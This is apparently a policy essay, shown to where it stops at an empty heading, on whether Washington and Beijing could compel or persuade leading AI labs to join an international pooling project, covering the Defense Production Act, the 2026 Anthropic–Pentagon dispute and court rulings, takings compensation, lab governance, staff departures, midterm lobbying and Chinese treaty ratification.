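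Donald Trump's recent uses of the Defense Production Act have mostly relied on persuasion and money. In June 2026 he invoked its voluntary-agreement power to get arms manufacturers to discuss shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. On October 22 he used the Act to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining, as The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports. Neither use provides much evidence about forcing an unwilling company to comply.

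Most of the Act's powers are temporary and were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moves the date to December 11. The bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it on September 2.

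Congress therefore has to act again in December. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short extension as one likely outcome for the laws that expire together then. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, so another gap is a real risk. A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but let a president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August.

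Even with the Act in force, a lab would have several ways to resist an order under Title I. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its models but does not normally sell the weights. The order must also promote the national defense, which the Act defines to include military assistance to foreign countries. That definition could cover a project with allies, but it would be hard to stretch to giving models to China. A company that wilfully refuses an order risks a fine of at most $10,000, though its executives also risk up to a year in prison and a court can order the company to comply. A contract order also cannot force researchers to keep working, because the Constitution bans involuntary servitude.

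The Pentagon nearly tested some of this in a dispute with Anthropic. It wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a February 24, 2026, meeting at which Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said he might otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the models without those limits, or label it a supply chain risk.

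The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The government used two statutes, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the Washington court that the California court had already blocked one of the designations on March 26, seventeen days after the company sued.

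On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its full ruling against the broader measures, which had barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand. She also held that the designation did not meet the terms of the statute. Anthropic lost its claim that the measures violated the separation of powers. The ruling suggests that a lab could campaign openly against a pooling deal and expect some protection if a president tried to punish it for doing so.

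A month later the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the narrower exclusion, from the Pentagon's own systems and contracts. The statute in this case covers any person who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks fits that description even without bad intent, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In April the same court had refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing military procurement in wartime against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reports.

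On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion stays in force in the meantime (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026).

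For now, a president can take away a lab's defence business, but that may not be enough to make it cooperate. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter, against quarterly revenue of almost $17 billion. Anthropic puts the wider damage in the billions, yet nine months after the ultimatum the Pentagon still did not have the contract term it wanted. Hegseth could at least say that he had other suppliers. A president who had promised Beijing all the leading American labs could not replace one that refused.

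### Promises to transfer a lab or its assets

In April 1952, facing a steel strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorised the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after his order, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have treated as the main guide, makes the president's power depend on Congress. That power is strongest when Congress has authorised the president's action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

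In Truman's day, Title II of the Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but he had not followed its procedures. Congress let that title expire in 1953, so a president who seized a lab today would have to explain why he still had a power that Congress had allowed to lapse. An older provision of the Selective Service Act survives. It lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain compulsory orders if he pays fair compensation, but it covers only goods for the exclusive use of the American armed forces, so it would be hard to apply to a lab shared with China.

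The Supreme Court's latest ruling on emergency powers gives a president little support for using them to take a lab. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the majority distinguished the power to regulate imports, which the statute grants, from the power to tax, which belongs to Congress. By the same logic, a power to regulate a lab's dealings with foreigners would not include a power to take the lab. This is only an analogy, because the case concerned taxes. Three justices also dissented.

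The tariffs had been in place for about a year by then. If a president could transfer model weights in that time, a later loss in court would not bring them back, so slow courts might help him keep his promise. But courts grant emergency injunctions to prevent harm that money cannot repair, and the irreversible transfer of a company's most valuable secret seems an obvious case. Anthropic got its first injunction in under three weeks over a much less permanent injury.

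#### What compensation would cost

Congress could authorise the purchase of a lab, and the owners could then do little to stop it, because the remedy for a legally authorised taking is normally money. The compensation rule that Porcaro describes comes from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can count as property under the clause. Model weights probably qualify, so even an order to share a copy could create a claim for compensation.

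Anthropic's stock market listing gives the best available price for the company. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price of $83 a share, but about $1.27 trillion after the shares closed 17% higher, at $97.17. Both figures can be right only if they count different shares. The first implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13 billion. The higher count would make sense if it includes options and other shares that the company may still have to issue. At the closing price, the two counts put the company's value between $1.27 trillion and $1.76 trillion.

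The federal government spent about $7 trillion in fiscal 2025 and ran a deficit of about $1.8 trillion. Buying Anthropic alone would cost between 18% and 25% of that spending, and borrowing the money could nearly double the deficit. The purchase would cost at least 40 times the Pentagon's entire fiscal 2027 request for work under the Defense Production Act, which was about $30.4 billion. Four labs at Anthropic's price would cost between $5 trillion and $7 trillion, but that figure is very rough because Google's lab and xAI have no share price of their own.

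A buyer would also take on Anthropic's spending commitments of roughly $895 billion. But the government would own a business with large revenues, and much of the money would go from American taxpayers to American shareholders, so the cost to the country would be far smaller than the sum Congress would have to vote on.

A president might save money by taking only a copy of the weights, but the law measures compensation by what the owner loses, so the price would depend on how much the transfer hurt the company. If giving a model to a Chinese partner cut Anthropic's market value by a fifth, the loss would be at least $250 billion. The bill might be lower still if the government could get control at a discount, as Porcaro suggests, but owners would ask a court to ignore any fall in the share price that the government had caused in order to buy cheaply.

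Compensation raises the minimum the United States will accept in a deal, because members of Congress will want more from Beijing before they approve such a sum. It also makes the United States less likely to deliver on the deal if the president signs before Congress approves the money.

### How much easier it is to stop a lab than to hand one over

The events of 2026 support the view that stopping a lab is far easier than compelling it to cooperate. The Commerce Department used a letter to cut off every customer's access to one of the world's most advanced models. The Pentagon spent months using threats, sanctions and lawyers to try to get a model from the same company on the Pentagon's terms, and failed.

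But the two demands differed in kind as well as direction. The June order delayed sales for a couple of weeks, while the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up limits that the company considered essential to its purpose. An order to stop training would threaten the company at least as much as the Pentagon's demand did, and might meet the same resistance. So the difference is large for releases and foreign access, where the president already has the legal power. It is smaller for training, because both a ban and a takeover need Congress, though a ban would cost the Treasury much less.

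If a company wants to join the project, the president mainly has to issue export licences, which he can do without a vote. Stopping all of the company's competitors from training would then become the harder half of the bargain.

A president might also recruit a lab by threatening to use his power to stop it. Anthropic said that applying the June standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If owners expected that to happen unless they joined, having no deal would look much worse to them. The threat of quotas changed the choice for Japanese textile firms in a similar way in 1971. No president has tried this with an AI lab. The California ruling suggests a limit, because Judge Lin questioned the government's security argument and found that the government wanted to punish a critic. The Washington ruling is more favourable to a president, since two of the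 three judges accepted a security reason for penalising a company that refused a contract term.

### European governments

Property law probably constrains European governments less than it does Washington. The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of companies as well as people, but it allows a government to take them in the public interest and under conditions set by law. After Britain nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding industries in the 1970s, the former owners argued that their compensation was far too low. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their case in 1986 and held that the Convention does not guarantee full market value in every case. Britain's Parliament can also act quickly. In April 2025 it passed a law in a single day giving ministers power to direct British Steel's Chinese-owned plant at Scunthorpe. But these powers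 would not let a prime minister deliver Google DeepMind to a joint project. The lab has its headquarters in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it, and it depends on Alphabet's computing, some of it outside Britain, and on technology that American export controls may cover. If Britain took over the London office, the staff could leave and the models could be held elsewhere. A British promise to contribute DeepMind would need Alphabet's consent and probably Washington's, which makes the promise harder to keep without giving Britain much basis for insisting on minimum terms.

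## Investors, boards and lobbying as informal vetoes

Alphabet could keep DeepMind out of a joint project without anyone casting a public vote. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes, and its board decides which large contracts it signs. Neither the founders nor the board have any part in approving treaties, but a government's promise to contribute the lab would probably fail if they refused. Putnam defines ratification broadly enough to include such people, who at a private lab include directors, investors, suppliers and staff. Lobbyists add another obstacle by trying to change how Congress votes.

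A legislature could override a lab's board by passing a statute to take over the lab and pay its owners. Without such a statute, a president needs the company's agreement, and company law determines who can give it.

### What directors may agree to

Delaware law governs the directors of most large American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet. It requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Judges rarely overturn an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. A board could therefore license a model to a joint project for a modest fee if it believed the likely alternative was a ban on training.

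But the board would need a reason connected to the company's value. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two controlling shareholders of craigslist, a classified-ads website, defended a takeover barrier as protecting the site's culture of public service. A Delaware judge struck it down, reasoning that a for-profit company cannot follow a policy that openly aims not to maximise its value for shareholders. Directors who gave model weights to a Chinese partner purely for the good of humanity would face the same objection.

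The form of the deal also affects who has to approve it. A merger like the one Goldstein and Salib propose would normally need both board approval and a shareholder vote. If the board sold control of the company for cash, it would have to seek the best price reasonably available. A licence to use one copy of the weights probably needs no shareholder vote, because the company keeps the original. Shareholders might still sue, arguing that a copy in a competitor's hands destroys most of the value of their shares.

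Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors have more room to consider interests other than shareholders'. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The Delaware statute also requires directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. A board could cite these duties to justify a joint project that cost shareholders money, or to turn down an excellent price if it thought that sharing its models with China was dangerous.

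Shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for getting this balance wrong. At a listed company, they need to hold only $2 million of stock between them, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. It is hard to predict how a court would rule because the law is largely untested for companies worth trillions, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

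Beijing could offer higher licence fees to a board that refused a deal over money, but this would not win over a board that refused on grounds of mission because it thought the terms unsafe. If the board objected only to certain terms, such as moving the weights abroad, the president could credibly use its objection to insist on better ones. If it objected to the whole project, he could not deliver the lab's participation on any terms.

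### Who controls the leading labs

| Lab | Who has control | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with 50.1% of ordinary votes, and a trust that elects most directors | Delaware public benefit corporation |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation that appoints the directors | Delaware public benefit corporation |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | Ordinary Delaware corporation |
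| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of votes | Ordinary Delaware corporation |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Ordinary Texas corporation |

At three of these companies, a president would mainly have to persuade one or two people. That should be easier than persuading 67 senators, but those people could end the project on their own. Delaware law generally lets a controlling shareholder refuse to sell, even at a price other shareholders would welcome.

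Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in its share, directly elects three of the company's seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders have a majority of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but Head Topics notes that a board committee must consent, and the founders will probably control that committee. If the other six split evenly over a joint project, the seventh director, whom both the Trust and the founders had accepted, would decide.

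Some of Anthropic's staff also have a formal vote on certain special matters. It comes from a special class of shares, which they hold mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. They could therefore still block a president who had won over the trustees.

OpenAI's foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. If a joint project counted as a safety measure, the directors might have to ignore what it cost investors. Microsoft, which held about 27% of the company in October 2025, would surely call the project a commercial deal. An agreement that the two companies announced that month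 also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, so an exclusive transfer would probably need Microsoft's consent.

Public benefit status may not last. xAI dropped it in 2024. A Delaware company can do the same by shareholder vote, so Beijing should be careful about relying on a mission that the owners could change.

### Suppliers and shareholders

Suppliers would want to know who would pay them. Most of Anthropic's cloud contracts are noncancelable, according to thezvi. They include up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips it rents from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. According to The Tech Portal, about $69.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments falls due within twelve months, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

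If a joint project stopped Anthropic from selling its models, that money would cover the bills for about 23 months at the same rate. The November share sales raised roughly another $105 billion, which would extend this to about three years and five months. Both periods would be shorter in practice, because the calculation leaves out every other cost. A government project would have to take over the contracts or negotiate its way out of them.

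Suppliers should be easier to satisfy than founders because they mainly want to be paid, which a government could do. But some are also investors. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing. If pooling lowered the value of those shares, payment for chips would not fully compensate them.

Putnam expects the people with the most at stake to have special influence over ratification, but warns that they also tend to hold the most extreme views on their own issue. In the Law of the Sea talks, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. If each group sets the negotiating position on its own issue, the whole package is almost certain to be unacceptable to other countries. An American offer could fail the same way if the founders wrote the clause on control,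 the cloud companies wrote the clause on chips, and the investors wrote the clause on compensation.

Ordinary shareholders have less influence. Anthropic warns in its filing that they may find it difficult to replace directors and managers (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). They can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise capital and reduce the value of employees' shares. This might affect Anthropic quite soon, since it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second.

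A stock market listing also makes secrecy harder. A listed company must normally report a major contract within four business days, so a president could hardly hide a deal from the firms' investors the way Sato hid his textile promise from manufacturers. OpenAI has also taken steps towards going public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. As more labs list, investors become more likely to react to a pooling deal before either government has carried it out.

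### Staff who can leave

Staff can press a board to reverse a decision it had the legal right to make. In November 2023, OpenAI's board exercised its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote on the decision, but Altman returned within five days and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

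The threat worked because nearly all the staff joined it and they all had other jobs to go to. Staff protests with less support have had mixed results. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Around a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. When employees protested in 2024 against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google dismissed about 50 of them and kept the contract.

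California, where most of the leading labs are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If one lab joined an international project and the others stayed out, its researchers could move to a competitor the next day. Under Forethought's plan, members would stop all other frontier training, so researchers would have fewer places to do the same work and their threat to leave would be weaker. Researchers could still retire, start a company in another field or do their new jobs badly.

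Anthropic's listing makes leaving more affordable for staff, since a researcher who dislikes a government project could sell their shares and resign wealthy. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Most existing holders will be free to sell the rest by about mid-May 2027.

The earlier example treated delivery as all or nothing, but staff departures could make it partial. Suppose Beijing would gain 100 from full delivery, with 60 coming from models and chips and 40 from the researchers' continued work. If half of that work continues, Beijing receives 80 for its contribution of 70, a net gain of 10. If everyone leaves, it loses 10. Beijing breaks even when a quarter of the work continues. Because some researchers contribute more than others, that much work might continue even with most of the staff gone, or might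 not continue after a few dozen key people resigned.

The risk that researchers will leave is of little use to the president in winning better terms, because he can't show Beijing exactly which terms would make them go. The researchers may not know themselves until they see the project's management, location and security rules. So the risk would mostly lower the value of his promise.

### What AI companies bought in the 2026 midterms

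AI companies and their investors can also oppose a deal through Congress. Two networks of political committees together spent at least $117 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation, while the other, Public First, wants stricter rules. Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

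| Network | Prominent backers | Spending | Candidates who won seats in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future has a success rate of 85%, but many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Most of those it backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. A donor who gives mainly to expected winners will have a good record even if the money changes nothing. The donations might still buy access to the winners later, but election results can't show whether they do.

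In the best-known contest, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and he lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more, $15 million, supporting him. Many people credited Leading the Future's money for his defeat, and its attacks may have worked, but it's impossible to separate their effect from other influences on voters in a single primary.

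Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. NDTV Profit reports a figure of just over $4.1 million. Graham lost, although Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier.

The election results don't offer much support for the idea that the industry's spending worked, though Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News before the general election that it was "absolutely working". *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries by late October but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The Intercept argues that they pulled back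 once they saw how unpopular AI and data centres were. Democrats won decisively, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes several who campaigned against the industry.

Some influence might never show up in election results. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of the industry, argues that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers out of regulating AI at all. A legislator might quietly drop a bill because of what happened to Bores. Such an effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

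#### The fight over state laws

Federal pre-emption is a better test of influence because it is Leading the Future's clearest goal. A pre-emption law would replace the states' separate AI rules with one national system. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Leading the Future launched the following month. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported in April 2026 that the Trump administration also wanted a single federal framework. Despite the industry's money and the president's support, supporters and opponents were still arguing after the midterms over whether Congress should pass one.

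The industry might still be able to block a treaty on pooling, even if it cannot pass a pre-emption law. Such a law needs majorities in both houses and usually 60 senators to end debate, whereas just 34 senators can defeat a treaty. None of this spending was about pooling, though, so the midterms are weak evidence of how many senators the industry could win over on that question.

Companies also have reason to fear politicians. Anthropic warns in its listing documents of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety positions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). A company that expects such treatment might accept a joint project to avoid something worse, or spend more on sympathetic candidates.

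### Wanting more and wanting different things

The two networks' dispute matters for pooling because it is about what kind of rules to have. In Putnam's terms, it is a heterogeneous conflict. In a homogeneous conflict, everyone at home wants more of the same thing and disagrees only about how much to risk for it. For example, if countries negotiated an agreement to limit oil imports, every American would like a larger American share. In a homogeneous conflict, the negotiator can use the hard-liners as a threat in talks with other countries, and every extra concession he wins makes ratification more likely.

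In a heterogeneous conflict, a concession that wins over one group may alienate another. Some Americans opposed the Versailles Treaty because it was too harsh on Germany, and others because it was too lenient. A negotiator in this position can't simply ask for more, but may find what Putnam calls "silent allies" on the other side, such as German unions that welcomed foreign pressure on their own government to spend more.

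Pooling would probably divide the AI industry. Chip companies want to sell chips, including to China. China Focus reports, from 2024 figures, that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more revenue in China than in the United States. It also reports that the industry's trade body publicly warned that export controls could harm American chipmakers. These firms might support Beijing's request for more chips in a joint data centre, but would probably oppose a limit on the world's total computing power.

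Developers would also disagree with one another. A limit on training would tend to preserve the current ranking, which suits a company in the lead better than one that hopes to overtake it. A smaller developer might prefer a joint project that gave it access to the best model. The leading labs would have more to lose, because they would have to provide that model. No company has said publicly how it would respond to a real pooling offer, so these are guesses based on their commercial interests.

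Putnam's example of a population divided 45/45/10 suggests that such divisions could help a president. Suppose deal A limits training but leaves the labs private, and deal B creates a joint lab. If 45% of those with a say would accept only A, 45% only B and 10% either, each deal can pass with 55%.

The example assumes a vote, but informal vetoes don't require a majority. Suppose each of the 45% groups includes enough researchers, founders or cloud companies to wreck a project by withdrawing. The first group can then block B and the second can block A, so neither deal survives. If 90% would accept only A and the other 10% would accept either, A still works because everyone prefers it to no deal. Division that helps a president in Congress could therefore prevent the same agreement inside the labs.

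The best evidence of what AI staff want is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in favour of pacing the development of the most capable AI systems. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it in July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. That is a lot of people to support a position that could cost them money. They are still a minority of the workforce, since they would make up only about a fifth of Anthropic's staff even if they all worked there.

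The companies' support also has conditions. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to pace training and release for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times. thezvi reads the company's filing as more guarded. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but would slow down further only if the whole industry did. The filing also presents AI that improves AI as central to the business, and says that Anthropic will lose to its competitors without it. An agreement that bound every lab could meet the condition that the whole industry slow down, so the letter is a hopeful sign for a shared limit on training.

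Employees who support pacing AI development may not agree to pool it in a joint lab. Anthropic would keep its weights, shareholders and staff under a training limit, but would have to give up some or all of them to a joint lab, which might include Chinese engineers. An employee who signed the letter in July could still resign if a joint lab took over the weights. The letter is therefore compatible with nearly half the workforce being willing to join such a lab, or almost none of it.

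## Whether Beijing faces fewer hurdles, and whether its promises last

Beijing needs fewer formal approvals than Washington to sign a pooling deal. China's leaders do not need the votes of 67 senators, and a Chinese lab that defied them could hardly expect a court to take its side. But needing few approvals does not ensure that a government can make its labs comply or that it will keep its word. Beijing has a great deal of control over its labs, though most of the documented cases involve stopping them from doing something. The evidence that its promises would last longer than Washington's is weak.

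### Approval in Beijing

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on treaties and important agreements. The committee has about 175 members and acts for the full legislature between its yearly sessions. A 1990 law lists what must go to the committee, including political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve most other agreements. The committee usually meets every two months and decides by simple majority, so it could ratify a pooling treaty within weeks of signing.

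In practice the Communist Party's leaders decide first. Xi Jinping heads the Party's top body, the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, and chairs the commission that sets foreign policy. A major treaty reaches the legislature only once the Party's leaders support it, and there is no publicly known case of the legislature's committee rejecting one. The committee has occasionally rejected other government bills, such as a fuel-tax amendment to the highway law that failed by a single vote in April 1999 and passed six months later. Rejecting a treaty that Xi had negotiated would be a far bolder step.

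China doesn't always ratify the treaties it signs. It signed the nuclear test ban in 1996 and the main international covenant on civil and political rights in 1998, and has ratified neither. Presumably the leadership doesn't want to ratify them, whereas Bill Clinton wanted the Senate to approve the test ban and lost. When China's leadership does want a deal, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can approve it before the terms are final. It approved China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in August 2000, more than a year before negotiators settled the final terms.

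### Whether Beijing can plead pressure at home

In Putnam's theory, this freedom weakens a government's bargaining position, because diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less believable than a democracy's when they say that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal. Putnam's example is the talks over Trieste, a port that both Italy and Yugoslavia claimed after the Second World War. Yugoslavia's negotiator later played down the difficulty of getting Slovene nationalists to accept the settlement, since his government could always influence public opinion if it wanted to. An Italian negotiator who knew that had little reason to make concessions for the sake of the Slovenes.

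In the earlier example, where the two governments divide 100 points of control, China would let the United States have up to 70. Suppose Beijing claims that public anger has lowered this limit to 60. American negotiators who think Xi can get any deal past his legislature and censors will doubt the claim and keep asking for 65.

#### The fight over WTO entry

Chinese leaders do meet resistance at home, and the best-documented example concerns trade. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington to secure American support for China's entry into the WTO. He offered large concessions, including letting foreigners own up to 51% of some telecommunications businesses. Clinton turned the offer down, partly because he doubted that Congress would accept it, and his trade office then published a list of Zhu's concessions.

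Ministries and state industries in China now saw what they would lose under the deal. Joseph Fewsmith describes the backlash in *China and the WTO* (1999). Critics compared Zhu's concessions to the Twenty-One Demands that Japan made of China in 1915, and the minister responsible for telecommunications reportedly offered to resign. On May 7 American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but Beijing suspended the trade talks.

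The two governments reached a deal that November, after Zhu joined the negotiations in person. The limit on foreign ownership in those telecommunications businesses was now 50%. The Schelling conjecture would predict this, but the gain is small, and other things had changed too. American companies had criticised Clinton for rejecting the April offer, which gave him more reason to settle. The Americans won long-lasting safeguards against surges in Chinese exports.

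Like Eisaku Sato with his textile promise, Zhu had offered concessions that ministries and industries at home had not accepted. Unlike Sato, Zhu still delivered his deal, though the opposition delayed it by seven months. The case suggests that rival ministries can affect the timing and some of the terms of a Chinese agreement, but the leadership can overrule them when it is determined enough. Zhu also governed under Jiang Zemin, who had to share more power with his colleagues than Xi does.

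#### Protest and the Party elite

The embassy bombing is also one of the main cases in Jessica Chen Weiss's *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013). The government let crowds besiege American diplomatic buildings for several days. Weiss argues that allowing the protests was a risky and therefore credible signal, because nationalist crowds can turn against their own government and are harder to stop once they are on the streets. It gave Washington reason to believe that China's leaders could not easily back down. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the government kept protesters off the streets, which Weiss reads as a sign that it wanted a compromise. It released the American crew after 11 days.

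This gives Beijing only a partial answer to Putnam's point, because the government that cites public anger also decides whether the public may gather, so it can remove the constraint itself. Its claim to be constrained is most believable after a real shock, such as an embassy bombing. It would be hard to produce similar anger over the number of votes on a joint lab's board, especially if most of the terms were secret.

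A leader's colleagues could also punish him. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks studies how leaders are punished at home when they make a threat and then back down. She finds that most kinds of autocracy can signal resolve about as well as democracies, because members of the elite can act together to remove a leader who has embarrassed the country. The exceptions include regimes in which one person controls the careers of everyone who might remove him. Xi abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies in 2022, so China has moved towards that exception. He would find it harder than Jiang did to say that his colleagues won't let him make a concession.

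#### Terms that look like foreign control

China's leaders might themselves find some terms unacceptable. Between the 1840s and the early twentieth century, foreign powers forced China to sign what Chinese histories call the "unequal treaties". These opened Chinese ports, gave Hong Kong Island to Britain and exempted many foreigners from Chinese courts. Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, links memories of these treaties to Beijing's suspicion of arms control, which it tends to see as a way for stronger countries to stay ahead. Beijing could easily describe Forethought's plan as another unequal treaty, because China would join late, on terms others had written, and the United States would hold a majority of the votes.

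A dispute over Nvidia's H200 chips suggests how this might work. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. American rules required that the US government receive a share of the sales revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing. By late May, Nvidia had delivered none. Donald Trump said that China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan article also blames the American conditions, which raised fears of tampering, and says that accepting them could amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules.

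Chinese companies might have received as many as 750,000 chips, which was a lot to give up over conditions. But Trump's explanation could also be right. Chinese-made AI chips had more than 41% of the domestic market in 2025, according to the article, and a government trying to build up that industry had a commercial reason to keep Nvidia out. The case shows that Beijing will turn down useful hardware, but not how much national pride contributed to the decision.

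Beijing's ministries may also want different things from an AI agreement. In his speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. In Putnam's terms, an American negotiator might find silent allies among Chinese officials who want exports and growth. But those officials would have to persuade Xi, because they could not outvote him.

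### What the state can make Chinese labs do

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it. Alibaba trades on the New York and Hong Kong stock exchanges, and Moonshot has raised money from private investors, including Alibaba. These firms have owners who would lose money in a bad pooling deal and researchers who might dislike working under it, but they have much less power to refuse than their American counterparts.

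#### Staff and their families

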